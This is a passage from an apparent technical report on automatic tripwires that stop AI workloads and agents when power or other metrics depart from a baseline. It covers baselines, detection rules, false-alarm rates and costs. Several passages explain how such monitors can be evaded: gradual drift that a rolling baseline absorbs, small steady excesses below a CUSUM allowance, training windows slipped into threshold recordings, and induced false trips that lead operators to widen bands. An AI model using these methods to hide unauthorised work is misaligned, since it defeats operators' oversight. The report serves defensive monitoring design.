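In the cases so far, the operator has had a period of healthy operation to measure. Chen, Chien and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is believing*, argue that this is often unrealistic in cloud data centres. They study what they call silent inefficiencies, faults that slow a job down without crashing it. A healthy run of a large training job can occupy thousands of GPUs for weeks, and because cloud providers keep replacing their hardware, they would have to keep rebuilding the baseline. They also cannot see the details of the workload, which are inside their customers' virtual machines. Since providers set up machines in batches, a configuration mistake can affect a whole batch from the first day, leaving no healthy peers or healthy history to compare against.

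Chen and colleagues support this with a small experiment on two V100 GPUs. They placed a communication process on the side of a server far from the network card, which made the job take 10.5% longer. They then trained Prodigy, an existing detector, on one healthy run. More than half of its error scores from fault-free runs were above the alarm level. Because Prodigy had only one run to learn from, this is evidence against baselines built from too little data more than against baselines in general.

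Their alternative, Unveil, compares a workload with its own earlier behaviour. It samples about 400 metrics ten times a second and summarises them in overlapping three-second windows. Three statistical detectors compare each window with all previous windows. The first measures how far each metric is from its own average, the second detects unusual combinations of metrics, and the third tests how easily the window can be separated from the rest. If at least two detectors flag a window, Unveil identifies the three types of metric that departed most and checks that pattern against a list of known faults. It starts a repair only if the pattern matches one of them.

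Chen and colleagues tested Unveil on a cluster of L40S GPUs that they had not used to build the list of faults. They cut the GPUs' power to 100 watts while the GPUs were serving a language model, which reduced throughput by 7%. Unveil detected the fault in 33.6 seconds and ran a script that corrected it. In tests with injected faults, 40% of flagged windows matched the expected fault. In healthy runs, no flagged window matched any fault on the list. Monitoring lengthened a test job by about 1%.

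Unveil still uses a baseline, so these results do not show that a monitor can work without one. The baseline is very short, as the detectors start from the first five windows, which together span seven seconds. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the detectors may miss a fault that is present from the start and stays perfectly stable. This gap is serious for a tripwire, because if an unauthorised training run began with the workload, the monitor would use that run's metrics as its baseline. They also needed a healthy run in the laboratory to build the list of faults, which covers performance problems, not attacks.

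AWS recommends nearly the opposite for agents, which is to collect metrics for two to four weeks before relying on anomaly detection. This largely answers the objection about cost, because data from agents already at work require no dedicated test runs, but the objection about health remains, since the agent may have misbehaved during those weeks. Four weeks also provides little data if the baseline treats each of the week's 168 hours separately. It would have only four readings for Monday at 9 a.m., or two if collection stopped after two weeks.

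The two recommendations suit different operators. A company that runs one agent for months can wait four weeks and check what the agent did in that time, but a cloud provider whose customers start and stop jobs without notice cannot. The long, checked baseline is the better choice for an automatic stop wherever it is possible. If a job is too new or too brief to have one, the monitoring system should alert a person, who then decides whether to stop the job.

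### Renewing the baseline

Even a good baseline goes out of date, and an operator can renew it too rarely or too readily. Renewing too rarely causes false alarms. If requests to the example server grow by three per cent a month, the power at 25 degrees passes 5,250 watts in the third month, and from then on the fixed rule stops the server on ordinary days. AWS warns that a baseline frozen when an agent goes live will eventually flag every day as abnormal. It suggests renewing the baseline weekly for agents that developers are still changing, and monthly or less often for stable ones.

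Automatic renewal has the opposite fault, because it can absorb a harmful change. Suppose that an intruder adds work gradually, so that power rises by d watts a day, and that the baseline is the average of the last w days. The average lags behind the current reading by half the window, so the departure settles at

d × w / 2.

If power rises by 50 watts a week, it departs from a seven-day baseline by only 25 watts, a tenth of the threshold. After six months the server draws 1,300 watts more than it did at the start, and the rule has never fired. A fixed baseline would have caught the change after five weeks. A 28-day window increases the departure to 100 watts, still below the threshold. To trip the rule, power would have to rise by more than 71 watts a day with the seven-day window, or 18 with the 28-day window.

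A rolling baseline can absorb even a sudden change if the rule only sends alerts. Suppose power jumps by 300 watts on a Friday evening and stays there. After 28 hours, the seven-day average has risen by 50 watts, which brings the departure back within the threshold, and the alert clears before anyone returns on Monday.

AWS wants anomaly detection to catch slow trends but also recommends baselines that evolve automatically. These aims conflict, and its guidance does not explain how to reconcile them. Unveil has the same problem because it adds each new window to its reference. This lets it adapt to a new phase of training, but would also let it adapt to an intruder who acts slowly.

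One remedy is to run two rules at once. The first uses a rolling or conditional baseline with a narrow band to catch sudden changes. The second uses the last baseline that a person approved, with a wider band, to limit how far the first baseline can drift. The operator should leave out readings from around any trip when calculating a baseline, and should approve a new one only when recorded changes explain the difference from the old one.

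A conditional baseline can make this check quite specific. More users increase r, but the 30 watts per request per second should stay about the same. A hidden program that runs day and night raises the constant term instead. If next month's measurements put that constant at 2,300 watts instead of 2,000, with no recorded change to the server, the operator should find the source of the extra 300 watts before accepting the new baseline.

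## Setting the threshold and the decision rule

The operator has to decide how far a reading may depart from the baseline, and for how long, before the workload stops. In the running example, the limit is five per cent, or 250 watts.

### Where five per cent comes from

No known standard, law or AI company document prescribes stopping an AI workload when a metric departs from its baseline by five per cent. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP02 Establish proactive anomaly detection for agent cost patterns* recommends a warning at two standard deviations from the baseline and a critical alert at three. The standard deviation measures how widely readings scatter around their mean. In a normal distribution (a bell curve), about two-thirds of readings lie within one standard deviation of the mean. The same guidance suggests an alert when a reasoning loop uses five times the session's average number of tokens,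 or when tool calls reach three times their baseline rate. It presents these multiples as reasonable starting points, without deriving them.

Proposals for governing AI leave the threshold open. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, discuss checking that a chip's activity stays "sufficiently close to the baseline" recorded for permitted work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* put this idea into practice, which required choosing a rule for what "sufficiently close" means.

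The shutdown plans of 2026 are no more specific. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI is working on a ‘kill switch’*, OpenAI told members of Congress in September that its staff are expected to pause an activity after a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. OpenAI wants its monitoring to make such stops automatically, but the article mentions no metric or threshold. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* describes three bills before the United States Congress and also mentions no metric or threshold.

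Five per cent does appear in related work, but with other meanings. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* uses it for a probability of catastrophe high enough to demand government action. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads* uses it for the share of normal five-second recordings that the limit is meant to flag by mistake. The size of departure that this share corresponds to depends on how much normal readings vary. On a server whose normal readings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 100 watts, a limit that flags five per cent of them lies 196 watts from the baseline, a departure of 3.9%. With a standard deviation of 50 watts, it lies 98 watts away, or 2%.

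### Dividing by normal variation

Whether five per cent is strict or lax depends on how much the readings vary when nothing is wrong. The useful number is

z = threshold / standard deviation,

which gives the threshold in units of normal variation.

Suppose that a meter reads the example server's power once a second, and that the readings are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 100 watts. Then z is 250/100 = 2.5. A normally distributed reading lies more than 2.5 standard deviations from its mean 1.24% of the time, so a healthy server would produce about 1,070 false trips in the 86,400 seconds of a day if it kept running after each one. The first would come after about 80 seconds on average.

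If the standard deviation is 50 watts, z is 5 and the same rule trips falsely about once in 20 days. Halving the standard deviation cuts false trips by a factor of more than 20,000. But an operator with 1,000 such servers would still see about 50 false trips a day. The operator would need a z of 6.6, or a threshold of 332 watts, to reduce that to one a year across all the servers.

A percentage threshold also means different things at different levels of aggregation. A site with 1,000 of the example servers draws five megawatts, so a five per cent threshold equals the full power of 50 servers. If each server varies by 100 watts independently of the others, the site's standard deviation is about 3,200 watts (100 × √1,000). The threshold is then 79 standard deviations, and the rule would miss dozens of servers' worth of extra work. If the servers' power rises and falls together because they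 share the same users, the site's standard deviation is 100,000 watts and z is 2.5 again.

Measured prediction errors can be as large as the example threshold of five per cent. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (2025) describes a field trial in Phoenix in which software lowered an AI cluster's power draw when the electricity grid needed it. The typical (root-mean-square) error of the model that predicted the cluster's power was 4.52% of average power. A five per cent threshold is only 1.1 times that error, so if the errors were normally distributed, about 27% of the predictions would miss by more than five per cent even when nothing was wrong.

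*CRiDiT* (2026) gives an example of a threshold set below ordinary variation, though it measures people's trust in AI systems rather than computer use. Its software was designed to intervene when the gap between two trust scores exceeded a limit, which ranged from 0.06 to 0.08. The median gap was 0.148, so the software would have intervened on 103 of 144 steps. Lowering a threshold makes a rule more sensitive only if the variation stays the same. Legal tasks had the lowest limits because the designers wanted the most sensitivity there, but they would have triggered the fewest interventions because their gaps were smaller.

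### Why real readings break these figures

Readings one second apart are similar because a burst of requests or a warm afternoon lasts longer than a second. This correlation doesn't change the expected number of readings outside the band, but it clusters them, which makes any rule based on how long a departure lasts less reliable.

Suppose the server with a standard deviation of 100 watts stops only after five out-of-band readings in a row. If the readings are independent, a false trip happens about once a century. But if each out-of-band reading has an 80% chance of being followed by another, the same rule trips about 88 times a day.

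Correlation between readings also makes averaging less effective. The mean of 60 independent readings has a standard deviation of 100/√60, or 13 watts, so chance would practically never move it by 250 watts. If each reading has a correlation of 0.95 with the one before, and steadily lower correlations with earlier ones, the one-minute mean has a standard deviation of 67 watts. The rule then trips falsely about every four days.

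Real readings may also have heavy tails, meaning extreme values are more common than in a bell curve. *Robust Adaptive Control Charts* (2019) tested several detection rules on data in which 6% of the values came from a distribution with 6.25 times the variance of the rest. One rule seemed to detect changes fastest, but it raised many more false alarms than the others.

The same mixture would cause far too many false trips on the example server. If the server's standard deviation is 50 watts for 94% of readings and 125 watts for the other 6%, the overall standard deviation is 57 watts, and the normal formula predicts about one false trip a day. The actual number would be about 236. Nearly all of these trips come from the 6% of readings with the wider spread, which raise the overall standard deviation by only 7 watts.

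### Four decision rules

The standard methods come from factory quality control, where engineers must decide when a machine has drifted. In the formulas below, x is the latest reading minus the 5,000-watt baseline, and σ is the standard deviation, here 100 watts.

**A single-reading limit**, or Shewhart rule, fires as soon as one reading is too far from the baseline:

|x| > 3σ = 300 watts.

Factories usually set the threshold at three standard deviations. The rule uses only the current reading, so a hundred consecutive readings of 5,290 watts wouldn't trigger it.

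**A persistence rule** fires when at least k of the last n readings are beyond a limit. Several extreme readings seldom occur together by chance, so the limit can be narrower than for a single reading. *New Sensitizing Runs Rules for Shewhart type Control Charts with Applications* (2010) gives the limits that keep false alarms as rare as under the three-sigma rule, assuming independent, normal readings. For two readings in a row on the same side of the baseline, the limit is 1.781σ, or 178 watts. For five in a row, it is 0.568σ, or 57 watts.

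**An exponentially weighted moving average** (EWMA) is a running average that gives recent readings more weight. JMP's *Statistical Details for the EWMA Control Chart Platform* (2026), from a maker of statistical software, defines it in the form

E = λx + (1 − λ) × (previous E),

where λ is the weight on the newest reading and E begins at the target value, here zero. *Robust Adaptive Control Charts* uses λ = 0.1 with a limit of 2.835 standard deviations of E. Since E varies much less than a single reading, with a standard deviation of σ√(λ/(2 − λ)), or 23 watts, the limit is only 65 watts.

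**A cumulative sum** (CUSUM), which the British statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up departures and fires when the total is too large:

C = the larger of 0 and (previous C + x − k), firing when C > h.

The allowance, k, is a small amount that the rule subtracts from the departure at every reading. It is different from the k in the persistence rule. JMP's *Statistical Details for CUSUM Control Charts* calls h the "decision interval". Commonly, k is set to half a standard deviation and h to five standard deviations, which here are 50 watts and 500 watts. A second, mirror-image sum detects falls.

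In this invented series, the server's normal power rises by about 150 watts from the third second onwards.

| Second | Power (W) | Departure x | EWMA (limit 65) | CUSUM (limit 500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,040 | +40 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 4,930 | −70 | −3 | 0 |
| 3 | 5,130 | +130 | 10 | 80 |
| 4 | 5,240 | +240 | 33 | 270 |
| 5 | 5,020 | +20 | 32 | 240 |
| 6 | 5,230 | +230 | 51 | 420 |
| 7 | 5,140 | +140 | 60 | **510** |
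| 8 | 5,240 | +240 | **78** | 700 |
| 9 | 5,190 | +190 | 89 | 840 |

The single-reading rule never fires, and neither would the original five per cent rule, because no reading leaves the 250-watt band. The two-in-a-row rule does not fire until second 9, because a lower reading follows each of the high readings at seconds 4 and 6. The moving average fires at second 8.

The cumulative sum is the quickest. At second 4 it adds 240 − 50 = 190 to the previous 80. The ordinary reading at second 5 lowers it by only 30, so it keeps most of its accumulated value and passes 500 at second 7. Different random noise could have changed the order, so a proper comparison of the rules would average over many series.

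### How long each rule takes

The average run length is the mean number of readings before a rule fires. It should be long in normal operation and short after a harmful change. If a rule judges each reading separately and the readings are independent, the average run length is one divided by the chance that a reading fires the rule. The three-sigma rule fires on 0.27% of normal readings, so its average run length in normal operation is about 370 readings.

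JMP's *Using ARL (Average Run Length) to determine the performance* compares that rule with a cumulative sum that uses the settings above. The table gives its results converted for the example server, along with figures for two readings in a row, calculated from the 1.781σ limit.

| Lasting rise in power | Single reading (3σ) | Two in a row (1.781σ) | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 370 | 370 | 465 |
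| 50 W | 155 | 108 | 38 |
| 100 W (one σ) | 44 | 26 | 10 |
| 200 W | 6.3 | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| 300 W | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.6 |

After a rise of one standard deviation, the cumulative sum fires about four times as fast as the single-reading rule, even though it raises fewer false alarms. The moving average is about as quick as the cumulative sum. If every reading were 100 watts above baseline, the moving average would pass its 65-watt limit at the tenth reading. For large jumps, the single-reading rule is slightly faster because it needs only one extreme value. An operator who expects both kinds of change can run the cumulative sum and the single-reading rule together, but this raises more false alarms.

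Adding a persistence condition to a cumulative sum or a moving average is of limited use, because these rules already take past readings into account. *A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based" Process Monitoring Methods* (2021) re-examined published designs that added such a condition, for example by requiring two alarming values in a row. With the alarm limits corrected so that false alarms were equally rare, the versions without the condition performed better.

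Run lengths vary widely around the average. SigmaXL, another software company, simulated a cumulative sum in normal operation and found a median run length of only 255 readings, well below the mean. Half of all false alarms therefore come sooner than an operator who knows only the average would expect. The published tables also depend on assumptions that the last part of the example broke. According to SAS's *EWMACHART Statement*, the standard run lengths for moving averages assume that the data are independent and, typically, normally distributed.

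### Trading false alarms for delay

A run length of 370 may suit a factory that inspects one part an hour, but it means a false trip about every six minutes on a server that takes a reading every second. An automatic stop therefore needs a much higher limit, which takes longer to reach.

The American statistician Gary Lorden worked out in 1971 how good this trade can be. Let A be the average number of readings between false alarms. When A is large, no rule can have a worst-case average delay much shorter than

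ln(A) / I,

where ln is the natural logarithm and I is the average amount of evidence that one reading provides about the change. For independent, normal readings that shift by δ standard deviations, I = δ²/2. Page's cumulative sum reaches this limit if the operator tunes it to the right shift. The University of the Aegean's *Statistical Process Control* (2026) gives the tuning rule, which is to set k to half the shift that the operator wants to catch.

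For a 100-watt rise on the example server, δ is 1 and the shortest delay is about 2 × ln(A) seconds. Allowing one false trip a day means A = 86,400 and a delay of about 23 seconds. Allowing only one a year raises the delay to about 35 seconds, so the operator can avoid 364 of every 365 false trips by waiting 12 seconds longer.

The size of the change affects the delay far more. Halving the change from 100 watts to 50 quadruples the delay, to about a minute and a half with one false trip a day. A 250-watt rise takes about four seconds to detect.

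The single-reading rule uses the same data much less effectively. To limit it to one false trip a day, the operator would have to raise its threshold to 439 watts, and it would then take an average of 47 minutes to detect a 100-watt rise. Correlated readings lengthen all these delays because each new reading provides less new evidence, but a rule that adds up small departures is still faster than the single-reading rule.

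That sensitivity extends to errors in the baseline, so a rule that uses more past readings needs a more accurate baseline. Suppose the baseline is 5,000 watts but the true normal power is 5,060. The average time to a false trip then falls from 370 seconds to about 120 for the three-sigma single-reading rule, and from 465 seconds to about 27 for the cumulative sum with an h of 500.

### Working upward from normal variation

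One way to set the threshold is to decide how many false alarms are acceptable and find the value that produces that many. Since real readings don't follow the bell curve, researchers usually derive the threshold from recordings or simulations of normal work. Kimpson and colleagues simulated power traces from permitted workloads and set the limit so that 1% of the traces exceeded it. *CloudShield* (2021), a system for detecting abnormal activity on cloud servers, used a limit that would have flagged 20% of normal measurements.

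The number of false alarms per day depends on both the false-alarm rate and how often the rule makes a decision. A one per cent rate gives an average of one false alarm every hundred days if the rule decides once a day, but 864 a day if it decides every second. Requiring several windows to exceed the limit before raising an alarm can reduce the total. The monitor in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads* scores a new five-second window every second and raises an alarm when three of five consecutive windows exceed the limit. It raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work and took a median of three seconds to detect hidden training.

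The exact settings hardly mattered in that experiment because the scores for training and permitted work barely overlapped. The monitor still detected every training episode when the intended share of flagged windows varied from 1% to 10%, or when the persistence rule varied from two of three to five of five. When normal and harmful readings overlap more, the threshold needs careful tuning, and every setting produces some errors.

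Recordings provide limited evidence about how often rare events occur. As a rule of thumb, if a test of length T produces no false alarms, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate is about 3/T. The monitor raised no alarm in 28.5 minutes of normal decoding, so its true rate could still be as high as 6.3 false alarms an hour. An operator who wants to show that a tripwire stops harmless work less than once a month therefore needs about three months without a false trip.

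A threshold set from recordings of permitted work is also easy to spoil if some training gets into the recordings. The same study added 18 windows of training to the 340 windows of permitted work used to set the threshold. Training then made up five per cent of the set, the same share that the threshold was meant to leave above it. The threshold rose, and the monitor no longer detected any part of one disguised training run.

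### Working backward from the harm

Nothing in the upward method refers to harm. A threshold can produce one false alarm a year and still be too high to prevent what the operator fears. Nuclear engineers start from the other end. A safety analysis gives a limit, such as a pressure, that the reactor must never pass. The setpoint, which is the reading that shuts the reactor down, lies far enough below this limit to allow for errors in the instrument and for the further rise before the shutdown takes effect:

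setpoint = safety limit − instrument error − (rate of rise × response time).

Suppose that the example server's supply circuit can safely carry 5,600 watts. The monitor relies on GPU sensors that could be 200 watts out. Power can climb by 20 watts a second, and the system needs five seconds to detect a problem and stop the job. The setpoint is

5,600 − 200 − (20 × 5) = 5,300 watts,

which is six per cent above the baseline. Normal variation hasn't entered the calculation yet, but it decides whether the result is usable. With the standard deviation of 100 watts and the earlier assumptions, readings above 5,300 watts would cause about 117 false trips a day. A laboratory meter with an error of 10 watts would raise the setpoint to 5,490 watts, and the false trips would fall to about one in 24 days. If the setpoint lies inside the normal range, the operator needs a better meter, a faster stop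 or a steadier metric, because moving the threshold can only exchange one failure for the other.

The threshold for an overloaded circuit is easy to set because the circuit's limit is a number of watts. The harm from an unauthorised workload depends more on the total computing it does. Scher and Thiergart apply this reasoning to large training runs in a scheme where a data centre accounts for what its chips have done, then argues that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. At the site with 1,000 example servers, a five per cent tolerance leaves room for 50 servers, whose 400 GPUs provide 864,000 GPU-hours over 90 days. Whether that is acceptable depends on the size of the run the rule is meant to prevent.

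A cumulative sum suits this kind of limit because watts added up over seconds give joules, a unit of energy. Suppose the owner of one server will tolerate at most one kilowatt-hour (3.6 million joules) of unauthorised work. A threshold h of about 1,000 joules would keep false trips to one a day if the readings were independent. Raising h to 100,000 joules leaves a wide margin for correlated readings but is still far below the owner's limit. With the 50-watt allowance, a hidden program that draws 1,000 watts trips the rule in under two minutes. One that draws 100 watts takes about 33 minutes and has used 0.06 kilowatt-hours by then.

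However, the allowance lets a small, steady excess go undetected. A program that draws 40 extra watts never builds up a lasting total, yet it uses the owner's whole kilowatt-hour in 25 hours. To catch it, the operator has to lower the allowance, which requires a baseline accurate to within a few watts. Other harms, such as copying a valuable file, may use too little energy for any such budget to detect.

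An operator can choose the settings for a cumulative sum by assigning costs to false alarms and to late detection, then finding the settings with the lowest expected total cost. SAS calls this approach "economic design" and lists it alongside approaches based on run lengths and error probabilities.

### Rises, falls or both

The example rule stops the server when power falls too far below the baseline as well as when it rises too far above it. If normal readings scatter evenly around the baseline, watching only for rises halves the false trips, from about 1,070 a day to about 540. An operator who watches only for rises could instead lower the threshold from 250 watts to 224 and have the same number of false trips as the original rule.

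A hidden program that runs alongside the normal work increases power use, so an upper limit is suited to detecting it. AWS's multiples for agents are all upper limits too. A fall in power use is more likely to come from a failed GPU, a crash or a finished job. Stopping the workload then may achieve little because part or all of it has already stopped, so alerting a person is often enough.

But falls aren't always harmless. An intruder might replace the normal work with something lighter, or pause it to free the hardware. If the server is already close to its power limit, a new program may slow the old one and leave the total power draw almost unchanged. An operator can stop the workload automatically for rises and, for falls, either send an alert or use a wider threshold for stopping.

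### Requiring metrics to agree

Another way to reduce false trips is to watch three metrics, for example power, network traffic and token count, and stop the workload only when at least two are outside their bands. If each metric has a probability p of a false reading, and the three are independent, the probability that at least two are wrong together is

3p² − 2p³.

With p at 1.24%, false trips fall from about 1,070 a day to about 40.

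The same formula gives the detection rate. If a harmful event pushes each metric out of its band 90% of the time, at least two of the three will be out of band 97% of the time, so the vote makes strong signals more reliable. If each metric responds only 30% of the time, the vote detects the event just 22% of the time, so weak signals become easier to miss. An event that affects only one metric, such as a data theft that raises only network traffic, can never produce the two votes required.

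The weak assumption is again that the metrics vary independently. A burst of requests raises power, traffic and tokens together, and if all three always moved together, voting would prevent no false trips. Conditional baselines help because they remove the effect of known changes in load before voting. A vote between GPU power, temperature and utilisation adds less, since all three depend on how busy the same chip is.

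Nuclear plants also use two-of-three votes, but commonly between instruments that measure the same quantity. If one pressure sensor sticks at a high value, the reactor keeps running, and if one sticks at a normal value, the other two can still shut it down. Three power meters on one server would give the same protection against a faulty meter. They wouldn't reduce false trips caused by real but harmless changes in power, because all three would measure those changes correctly.

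## False alarms and what they cost

When a tripwire stops a workload, the probability that something harmful was going on depends on how accurate the rule is and how rare harmful workloads are. If harmful workloads are rare enough, most stops are false alarms even when the rule is very accurate.

### Why most alarms are false

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) introduces the problem with a medical test that gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. The disease affects one person in 10,000. In a population of a million, the test identifies 99 of the 100 sick people but also gives positive results to 9,999 healthy ones. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of being ill. People tend to guess a much higher figure because they overlook the base rate, which is how common the disease is in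 the population.

Bayes' theorem gives the same calculation for a tripwire:

P(harm | alarm) = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f).

Here b is the base rate, the share of workloads that are harmful. The detection rate, d, is the share of harmful workloads that raise an alarm, and the false-positive rate, f, is the share of harmless workloads that do.

Take a detection rate of 98.9% and a false-positive rate of 3.06%, which Rahman and Tajdari report for software that recognises training from GPU readings. Assume that one workload in 1,000 is harmful. Then

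(0.001 × 0.989) / (0.001 × 0.989 + 0.999 × 0.0306) = 0.031,

so about 3% of alarms are real. Out of 100,000 workloads, the rule would stop 99 of the 100 harmful ones and 3,057 harmless ones.

The figure of one in 1,000 is only an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Harmful workloads | Share of alarms that are real | False alarms for each real one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 78% | 0.3 |
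| 1 in 100 | 25% | 3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.1% | 31 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3% | 309 |

Reducing false positives raises the share of alarms that are real far more than catching more harmful workloads does. If one in 1,000 workloads is harmful, a rule that caught all of them would raise that share only from 3.1% to 3.2%, while cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth would raise it to 24%. Axelsson reached the same conclusion for a small computer network with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, even a detector that caught every intrusion could raise no more than one false alarm per 100,000 harmless events.

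The base rate also depends on what counts as one case. If an intruder uses the example server for one hour a year, only one second in 8,760 is harmful. This much lower rate is the base rate for a rule that judges each second separately.

A second test can help a lot. If it had the same accuracy as the first and made its mistakes independently, a workload that failed both would have a 51% chance of being harmful. As with votes between metrics, though, the mistakes are often not independent.

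### Snowflake's review of 610 alarms

Snowflake, a cloud data company, has published a review of alarms from software that monitors AI agents for signs that a user is directing them towards cyber misuse. Reviewers examined 610 flagged sessions from the company's internal data. They confirmed 21 detections, listed 2 more as candidates and marked 26 as needing more context. The other 561, or 92%, were authorised engineering and security work.

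The confirmed share, 3.4%, is close to the 3.1% in the worked example, but this is a coincidence. Snowflake doesn't give the number of sessions the software left unflagged, so nobody can calculate the base rate or the false-positive rate from the review. The figures are Snowflake's own, and the company says they don't represent accuracy in production.

The software also monitors agents' actions rather than processing metrics. Even with access to the users' requests, the tool calls and their results, it flagged security reviews, permission checks and ordinary troubleshooting, because these involve many of the same steps as an attack. A power meter provides even less information for telling authorised work from unauthorised work, since both can draw the same amount of power.

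### Harmless causes of a departure

Most of the harmless causes leave a record somewhere, though not in the power reading itself.

| Cause | Typical effect on a server's power | Where to look for an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware fault | Falls, often on every server in the job | Fault codes from the GPU driver |
| Checkpoint | Falls briefly | Training log |
| Restart | Stays low while data loads, then rises | Job scheduler |
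| Spare server joining a job | Rises from idle to full load | Job scheduler |
| New software | Settles at a different level | Record of code changes |
| Surge in demand | Rises with the number of requests | Request count |

Hardware faults are routine in large training runs. Lablup recorded 17 failure events in 55 days on its cluster of 63 servers, or about 4.9 per 1,000 servers a day. Five were faults in NVLink, the direct connection between GPUs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day for a recurring training job at Meta on about 32,000 GPUs. Hardware caused 78% of them, and GPU memory was the most common cause. The two studies count different events, so Meta's lower rate may not mean its machines were more reliable.

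At Meta's rate, a site with 1,000 of the example servers would have about 840 interruptions a year. If every interruption tripped the rule, and one intruder a year also did, only about one trip in 840 would be caused by an intruder. Raising the threshold wouldn't help much, because a halted server departs from its baseline by far more than five per cent.

Stopping the workload only when power rises would avoid many of these false trips, because most faults lower power. But recovery from a fault can raise it. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes spare servers that wait in a low-power sleep mode until another machine fails. When a spare joins the job, its load jumps from almost nothing to full without warning, as it would if an intruder had started a training run on it.

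Requiring a departure to last doesn't filter out every fault either. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication software for AI clusters, describes "gray failures", in which a component keeps working but more slowly, sometimes for thousands of training steps. Readings can also disappear. In *When GPUs Fail Quietly*, Bidollahkhani, Nordsiek and Kunkel (2026) studied GPUs that lost their connection to the server and found that the GPUs' readings often looked normal until the failure, then partly or completely vanished. If a monitor adds up the readings of the example server's eight GPUs, losing one 500-watt reading lowers the total by twice the threshold, even if the missing GPU is still drawing power.

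Engineers' deliberate changes also cause departures from the baseline. Wan and colleagues collected incidents from 778,135 training jobs over three months, and 17% were manual restarts to change code or data. One job on 1,000 GPUs went through 28 runs in ten days. Engineers kept improving how efficiently it used the hardware during that time, so a baseline from the first run might not have fitted the last.

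### What a false trip costs

A training job that stops without warning has to repeat the work done since its last checkpoint. Lablup measured an average loss of 59 minutes across 23 abnormal stops. Loading the checkpoint and data took a median of 31 minutes. Median downtime was 1.9 hours when software restarted the job automatically (based on only four recoveries) and 3.3 hours when people restarted it. For a job with 480 GPUs, the lost work and downtime total roughly 1,400–2,100 GPU-hours. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, one false alarm costs about $4,000–6,000.

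The servers in such a job wait for one another, so a trip on one can stop all sixty. The example server trips falsely once in 20 days when its readings are independent and have a standard deviation of 50 watts. If all sixty servers tripped at that rate, the job would stop about three times for every day it runs. With 59 minutes of lost work and 1.9 hours of downtime per stop, it would lose nearly 30% of its time.

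More frequent checkpoints reduce the lost work. A standard formula, which Lablup applied to its own cluster, gives the best interval as

T = √(2δM),

where δ is the time needed to save a checkpoint and M is the average time between stops. With 18 seconds per save and 56 hours between stops, the best interval was 45 minutes, a third of the interval that the cluster used for most of the period. One false trip a day would reduce M to about 17 hours and the best interval to 25 minutes. It would do nothing about the downtime. A tripwire that allowed 18 seconds for a final save would avoid most of the lost work, but it would also preserve an intruder's work.

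Salpekar and colleagues report faster recovery on far more hardware. At 100,000 GPUs, restarting takes up to ten minutes and wastes nearly 17,000 GPU-hours. They expect a failure every 18 minutes at that size, which would leave only 44% of the time for useful training. They therefore divide the job into groups of thousands of GPUs, so that the other groups continue when one fails. This shortens the stall to three minutes and raises useful time to 80%. With the same design, a false alarm that stops a single server would waste much less GPU time.

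Stopping a workload that answers requests loses little computing, but users get errors or have to wait. Stopping an agent partway through a task, such as moving a company's files to a new system, can be worse. Someone also has to investigate each alarm. At half an hour each, the 3,156 alarms in the worked example would take 1,578 hours to investigate, or 16 hours for every harmful workload found.

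### When automatic action worsened an outage

In October 2025, an automatic response to false signs of failure worsened an outage at Amazon's cloud service. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the outage began late on 19 October with a bug in the software that manages a database service's internet addresses. The automatic response became a problem several hours later, after the database had recovered.

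A backlog at Amazon had delayed the network settings for new servers, so some healthy servers failed the health checks run by load balancers, which distribute incoming connections among servers. The checks alternated between failing and passing, so the system kept removing servers and putting them back. This extra work slowed the health-check system, and the delays triggered an automatic failover that took more capacity out of service. Servers behind Lambda, a service that runs customers' code, were also terminated because of failed checks while Amazon still had trouble launching replacements.

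Amazon's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. on 20 October. People phoning businesses that used Amazon's call-centre service heard busy tones or silence before engineers switched off the automatic failover at 9:36 a.m. Switching it off brought the healthy servers back and ended the connection errors. AWS has since said it will limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove during such a failover.

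The signal in this case was a health check, but a rule that stops servers based on a processing metric could start a similar chain of failures. Suppose that 100 servers like those in the earlier example share 10,000 requests per second, so that each handles 100 and draws its usual 5,000 watts. If false alarms stop eight servers, the other 92 must handle about 109 requests per second each. Each extra request per second adds 30 watts, so each one's power rises to 5,261 watts. That is above the limit of 5,250, so the rule stops them all. A cap on how many servers the rule can stop at once would prevent this, but it would also prevent the rule from stopping all 100 servers at once if an intruder had taken them over.

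### How people respond to repeated false alarms

Axelsson found no experiments on how people respond to false alarms from intrusion detectors, so he turned to older studies of industrial control rooms, such as those in power stations and paper mills. He concluded from his reading of them that if half the alarms were false, most operators would already have lost faith in the system and would treat every alarm with extreme scepticism, but he called for more research. In the worked example, 97% of alarms are false.

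An automatic stop is harder to ignore than an alert, so people are more likely to get rid of the rule that triggers it. *Intrusion Detection*, a computer security lecture from the University of Texas at Austin, warns that frequent false alarms can lead people to disable a system. People can also weaken it by widening the allowed band, exempting certain jobs or restarting workloads without investigating. Software can also restart workloads without anyone deciding to. Lablup's system automatically restarted failed jobs after a median of 11 minutes, and a similar system would also restart a job stopped by a tripwire unless someone had configured it to treat trips differently from crashes.

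An attacker can take advantage of false alarms. Axelsson cites old security advice that the best time to get past an alarm is during normal working hours, when staff are used to false alarms. Someone who wanted to run a hidden workload could first cause a series of harmless trips, wait for the operator to widen the band, and then start the workload.

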